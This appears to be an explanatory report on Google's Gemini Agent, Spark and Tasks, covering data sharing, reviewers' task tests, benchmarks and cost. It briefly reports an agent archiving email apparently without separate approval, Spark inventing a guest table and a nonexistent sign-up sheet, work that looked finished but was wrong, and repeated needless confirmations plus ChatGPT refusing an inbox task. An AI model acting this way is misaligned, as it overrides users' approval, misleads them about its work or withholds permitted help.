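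That version replaces the Gemini Agent section with one on Spark that covers more data. Spark's remote computer stores files and code from the user's tasks, which can include sensitive information from connected apps. Turning Spark off deletes the data on both the remote browser and the remote computer. Google also made its general warning more specific. In May it told users to monitor Gemini's browsing closely, and by August it warned that Gemini might unexpectedly make purchases or share data with third parties.

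### Who else can see it?

Websites normally receive some of the user's information during a task, such as the driver's name and dates for a car rental. But Google says the agent may share information from the chat with the sites it visits, including content from connected apps used in that chat. The companies that run those sites handle the information under their own privacy policies, and deleting the chat in Gemini does not delete their copies. Users can reduce the risk by starting a new chat for each task, so that the agent doesn't share an earlier discussion of their email, for example.

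When a user shares a chat, Google includes screenshots of what the agent did in the remote browser, and anyone with the public link can open them. A user who shares a restaurant booking might also reveal their phone number or the contents of an account page.

After a user disconnects the Gmail app, the agent may still reach their email through the remote browser. Any saved Gmail sign-in remains in that browser until Google or the user deletes the browser data.

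## How reliably does it finish tasks?

No one seems to have measured how often Gemini Agent completes the tasks it starts. There are few independent tests, probably because the agent required a $250-a-month plan, and in each one a single person tried a handful of tasks. The agent did well at sorting email in those tests but had more trouble finishing a booking.

### Tests of Gemini Agent itself

Emma Roth of The Verge tried the agent in the week of its release. Her review, which appears in Digitpatrox's *Gemini 3 is almost as good as Google says it is*, is the most useful early test because it includes failures as well as successes. She first asked the agent to organize her Gmail inbox, which is one of Google's own examples. It found 99 unread emails from the past week and displayed them in an interactive chart, with reminder options for those that looked important and buttons to archive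 promotions. When she asked for a reminder to pay a bill, the agent added it to Google Tasks with the correct due date.

Other assistants did worse with the inbox. Perplexity's needed instructions on which emails to keep, archive or delete, and ChatGPT refused the task.

Roth then asked Gemini to pay the bill. It navigated the billing site and was close to asking for her payment details when she stopped it because of the security risks. The test therefore doesn't show whether it could have completed the payment.

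A restaurant booking went less well. Gemini almost finished without help, then told Roth that the reservation had a "cost". When she asked about it, Gemini said this probably meant the restaurant's 16% service charge. It then asked her three times to confirm the reservation and warned her again about a financial transaction. Roth does not report whether the booking went through. She thought she could have done these tasks far faster herself.

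DevX's *Gemini 3 Is a Leap, But Use the Agent Carefully* describes a video test by a reviewer it calls Matt. The agent opened its remote browser and navigated OpenTable, a restaurant reservation site, documenting its steps. It paused when it needed a login, and Matt had to step in. DevX praised Gemini 3 for coding and planning but concluded that the agent needed close supervision, partly because it might act before the user approved, though the article doesn't describe a case in which this happened.

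Amanda Caswell was much more enthusiastic in Tom's Guide's *Google just unlocked 'Agent Mode' for Gemini 3.1*. She uses the older name, but the feature she describes seems to be Gemini Agent with a newer model. She reports that it archived promotional newsletters and left draft replies for her to send. She says it can compare live prices for a trip to Tokyo and place a 24-hour hold on a hotel room, and its speed surprised her. But the article is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds, because most of her seven uses consist of a sample prompt and a few lines of praise, and she reports no failures.

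The agent does not always seem to ask before archiving email. When Roth asked it to organize her inbox, it gave her buttons to press. When Caswell told it to archive the newsletters, it did so, apparently without a separate approval.

Google tells users that a request usually takes a few minutes. None of these three accounts includes a timing to compare with that estimate.

### What do benchmark scores add?

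Web-task benchmarks measure the percentage of set requests, such as finding a product that meets certain conditions, that an agent completes by operating websites. In December 2024, Google reported that Project Mariner had scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark with several hundred tasks on 15 popular websites. Mariner was a prototype that used a much older model, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

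In June 2026, Google built the same ability into one of its general models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which can now operate browsers, mobile apps and desktops, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation*. Developers can use it to build their own agents.

More recently, Google reported a score of 56.3% for its Gemini 4 Neon model on AutomationBench, a test by Zapier, whose software connects business apps. That put the model in first place, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). The score can't be compared directly with Mariner's higher one because the two benchmarks set different tasks. It also doesn't apply to the free version of Tasks, which runs on the faster Hydrogen model.

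Even a score for the model that Gemini Agent uses would not give the product's success rate. In Matt's test, the model could operate OpenTable, but the task still stopped until he dealt with the login. Some websites block agents, and a better model may not get past them. Approvals add waiting time, so a three-minute task can take three hours if the user is away from the screen. But the product can read the user's email and calendar, which makes some requests easier than they would be for an agent without that access.

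Some people also question how well Google's scores predict everyday performance. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, covered a report that the new flagship model struggled in real-world use despite impressive results, though Google disagreed.

### How fast is it on a phone?

The best timing data comes from a related product, Google's task automation for phones, which taps and scrolls through Android apps much as Gemini Agent clicks through websites. Johnson (2026) tested it on two phones over five days for The Verge article *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*. At the time, it worked with only a few food delivery and ride apps.

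Gemini took about nine minutes to order a chicken teriyaki dinner. The menu listed chicken in half portions, and Gemini correctly added two. But it had trouble finding a side of greens that was in plain view, and made a couple of mistakes before it corrected itself.

Gemini did better at arranging a ride to the airport. Johnson put a flight on her calendar and asked for an Uber that would get her there in time. Gemini needed some help finding the flight, then suggested leaving at 11:30 or 11:45 AM for a 1:45 PM departure. After she confirmed a time, it set up the ride in about three minutes. Johnson had to correct very little in the final orders, and Gemini never placed an order without her.

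By November 2026, the feature had reached more phones and countries. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, asked it for rides to the airport and got a list of options with prices and confirmation that they did not include surge pricing. Adding groceries to a cart and repeating an old coffee order also worked, after some back-and-forth. Singh gives no times, so the two tests don't show whether the feature had become faster.

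### Tests of Spark and Tasks

Peters (2026), in *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*, tested Spark for The Verge soon after its release, using free access from Google. He asked it to draft an email to his wife with their average monthly grocery spending for 2026. He didn't give her name or say where the budget was, and the spreadsheet's file name doesn't contain the word "budget". Spark found her address and the right spreadsheet, and ended the draft with a sign-off the couple use only with each other. But it included the unfinished month of May in the average, which would normally make the figure too low.

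A request for help with a block party went badly. Spark made up a table of who was bringing what and drafted an email that mentioned a nonexistent sign-up sheet. When Peters asked for the sheet, Spark created it and added the link to the draft within a few minutes.

Peters then made three requests at once, which Spark finished in about four minutes:

- It added a monthly calendar reminder before his wife's birthday, on the correct days and in nearly the color he had asked for.
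- It drafted an email to his family about a television episode, but linked to a trailer and left his wife off the list.
- It wrote a checklist for getting their toddler ready for preschool, but could not share the document with his wife.

Of these problems, only sharing was something Spark could not do. The other mistakes were in work that looked finished. For example, a user who did not open the link would have sent the family the wrong video. Peters found himself constantly watching Spark or checking its notifications.

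Another reviewer had a similar experience shopping at Walgreens. In *I put Google's 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work* (2026), Spark found suitable products on sale and explained how to combine discounts. One promo code was invalid even though the reviewer had met the conditions Spark gave, but the other savings made up for it.

Reviews of Tasks are still scarce. Singh, who had long used Spark, wrote that it worked "absolutely perfectly" with Google's services. Singh uses it to draft Gmail replies, edit spreadsheets without knowing the formulas and watch for expected emails. This is a regular user's impression, not a count of successes and failures, but it fits the earlier tests, where email was also the strongest area.

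Google's own examples for Tasks are more ambitious. In one that Newsroom America describes, Gemini examined past bills after a surprise $389 electricity charge and traced it to a heat pump that was switching on at about 4 PM, during peak pricing. Companies naturally pick examples that worked. Rijo reports that Google acknowledges the agent still makes mistakes.

### Why do tasks fail?

Some tasks fail because the request leaves out details. 9to5Google tried more than 20 times to book travel with Gemini on new Samsung hardware, including a flight from London to Dublin. Booking usually worked only if the request included a day or date. Without one, Gemini tended to reply with flight information instead of starting the task. Spark made up block-party guests when it could have asked for the missing details. Tasks asked follow-up questions in Google's charger example, which may help, but no reviewer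 has repeated the same requests on an old and a new version.

Other failures come from pages that are hard for the agent to operate, such as the menu where Gemini had trouble finding the greens. Johnson reasonably expects direct connections between agents and apps to solve this, because an agent could receive the menu as data instead of searching a screen full of ads and photos. Google has added many such connections since Gemini Agent's launch. But Singh found on-screen control of third-party apps less frustrating than using apps with direct connections. A connection may offer only some of the app's features.

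Blocked sites are harder for Google to fix because each site's owner decides whether to allow the agent. DevX mentions blocking as a limit of Gemini Agent but doesn't name the sites. In the US, Tasks can partly get around this by phoning a business whose website it cannot use. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Google's calling agent cannot give a card number or pay during a call, so the user has to take over if a restaurant wants a deposit. Whether the agent can accept a table at 7:30 instead of 7:00 depends on the instructions the user approved before the call.

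Missing permissions and sign-ins caused several of the interruptions in these tests. In Johnson's phone tests, tasks tended to fail in the first minute or two, for instance because an app needed permission to use her location or still had a delivery address in Nevada. Gemini explained these failures poorly, so she had to find the problem and restart the task. Later versions have made the clearest progress on login interruptions, because Spark can use the user's own Chrome browser, which would avoid many of them.

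Finally, the user may run out of allowance. In *Gemini Ultra AI with Spark*, a post on Google's developer forum, Bob_E reported reaching the daily limit in less than 90 minutes after two Spark tasks (a family vacation search and an inbox cleanup). This is one complaint, and other users may have had no trouble. Google had advertised up to 200 Gemini Agent requests a day on the same plan, so either it measured Spark's usage differently or a single task could use a large share of the allowance.

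### Is it worth the time and money?

Speed matters less if the user can do something else while the agent works. A nine-minute dinner order that runs in the background and needs one minute of checking could save time, while a three-minute task that the user watches throughout saves none. Roth's restaurant booking and Peters's constant checking are therefore worse signs for the product than Johnson's slow dinner order.

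If the agent saved a subscriber ten minutes every working day, or about three and a half hours a month, the plan's original price would work out to roughly $70 for each hour saved. The plan also included other Google products, so the agent didn't have to justify the whole cost. Peters did not think Spark was good enough to be the only reason to subscribe, even after the entry price fell to $100. He could have done all his test tasks himself, though they would have taken longer.

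The free release of Tasks largely removes this objection in six countries, though users there still have to spend time checking its work and give it access to their data. The agent is most likely to be worth using for work that is slow to do by hand and quick to check, such as finding the one bill among 99 unread emails. It is probably less useful for booking a restaurant, which takes most people a couple of minutes.
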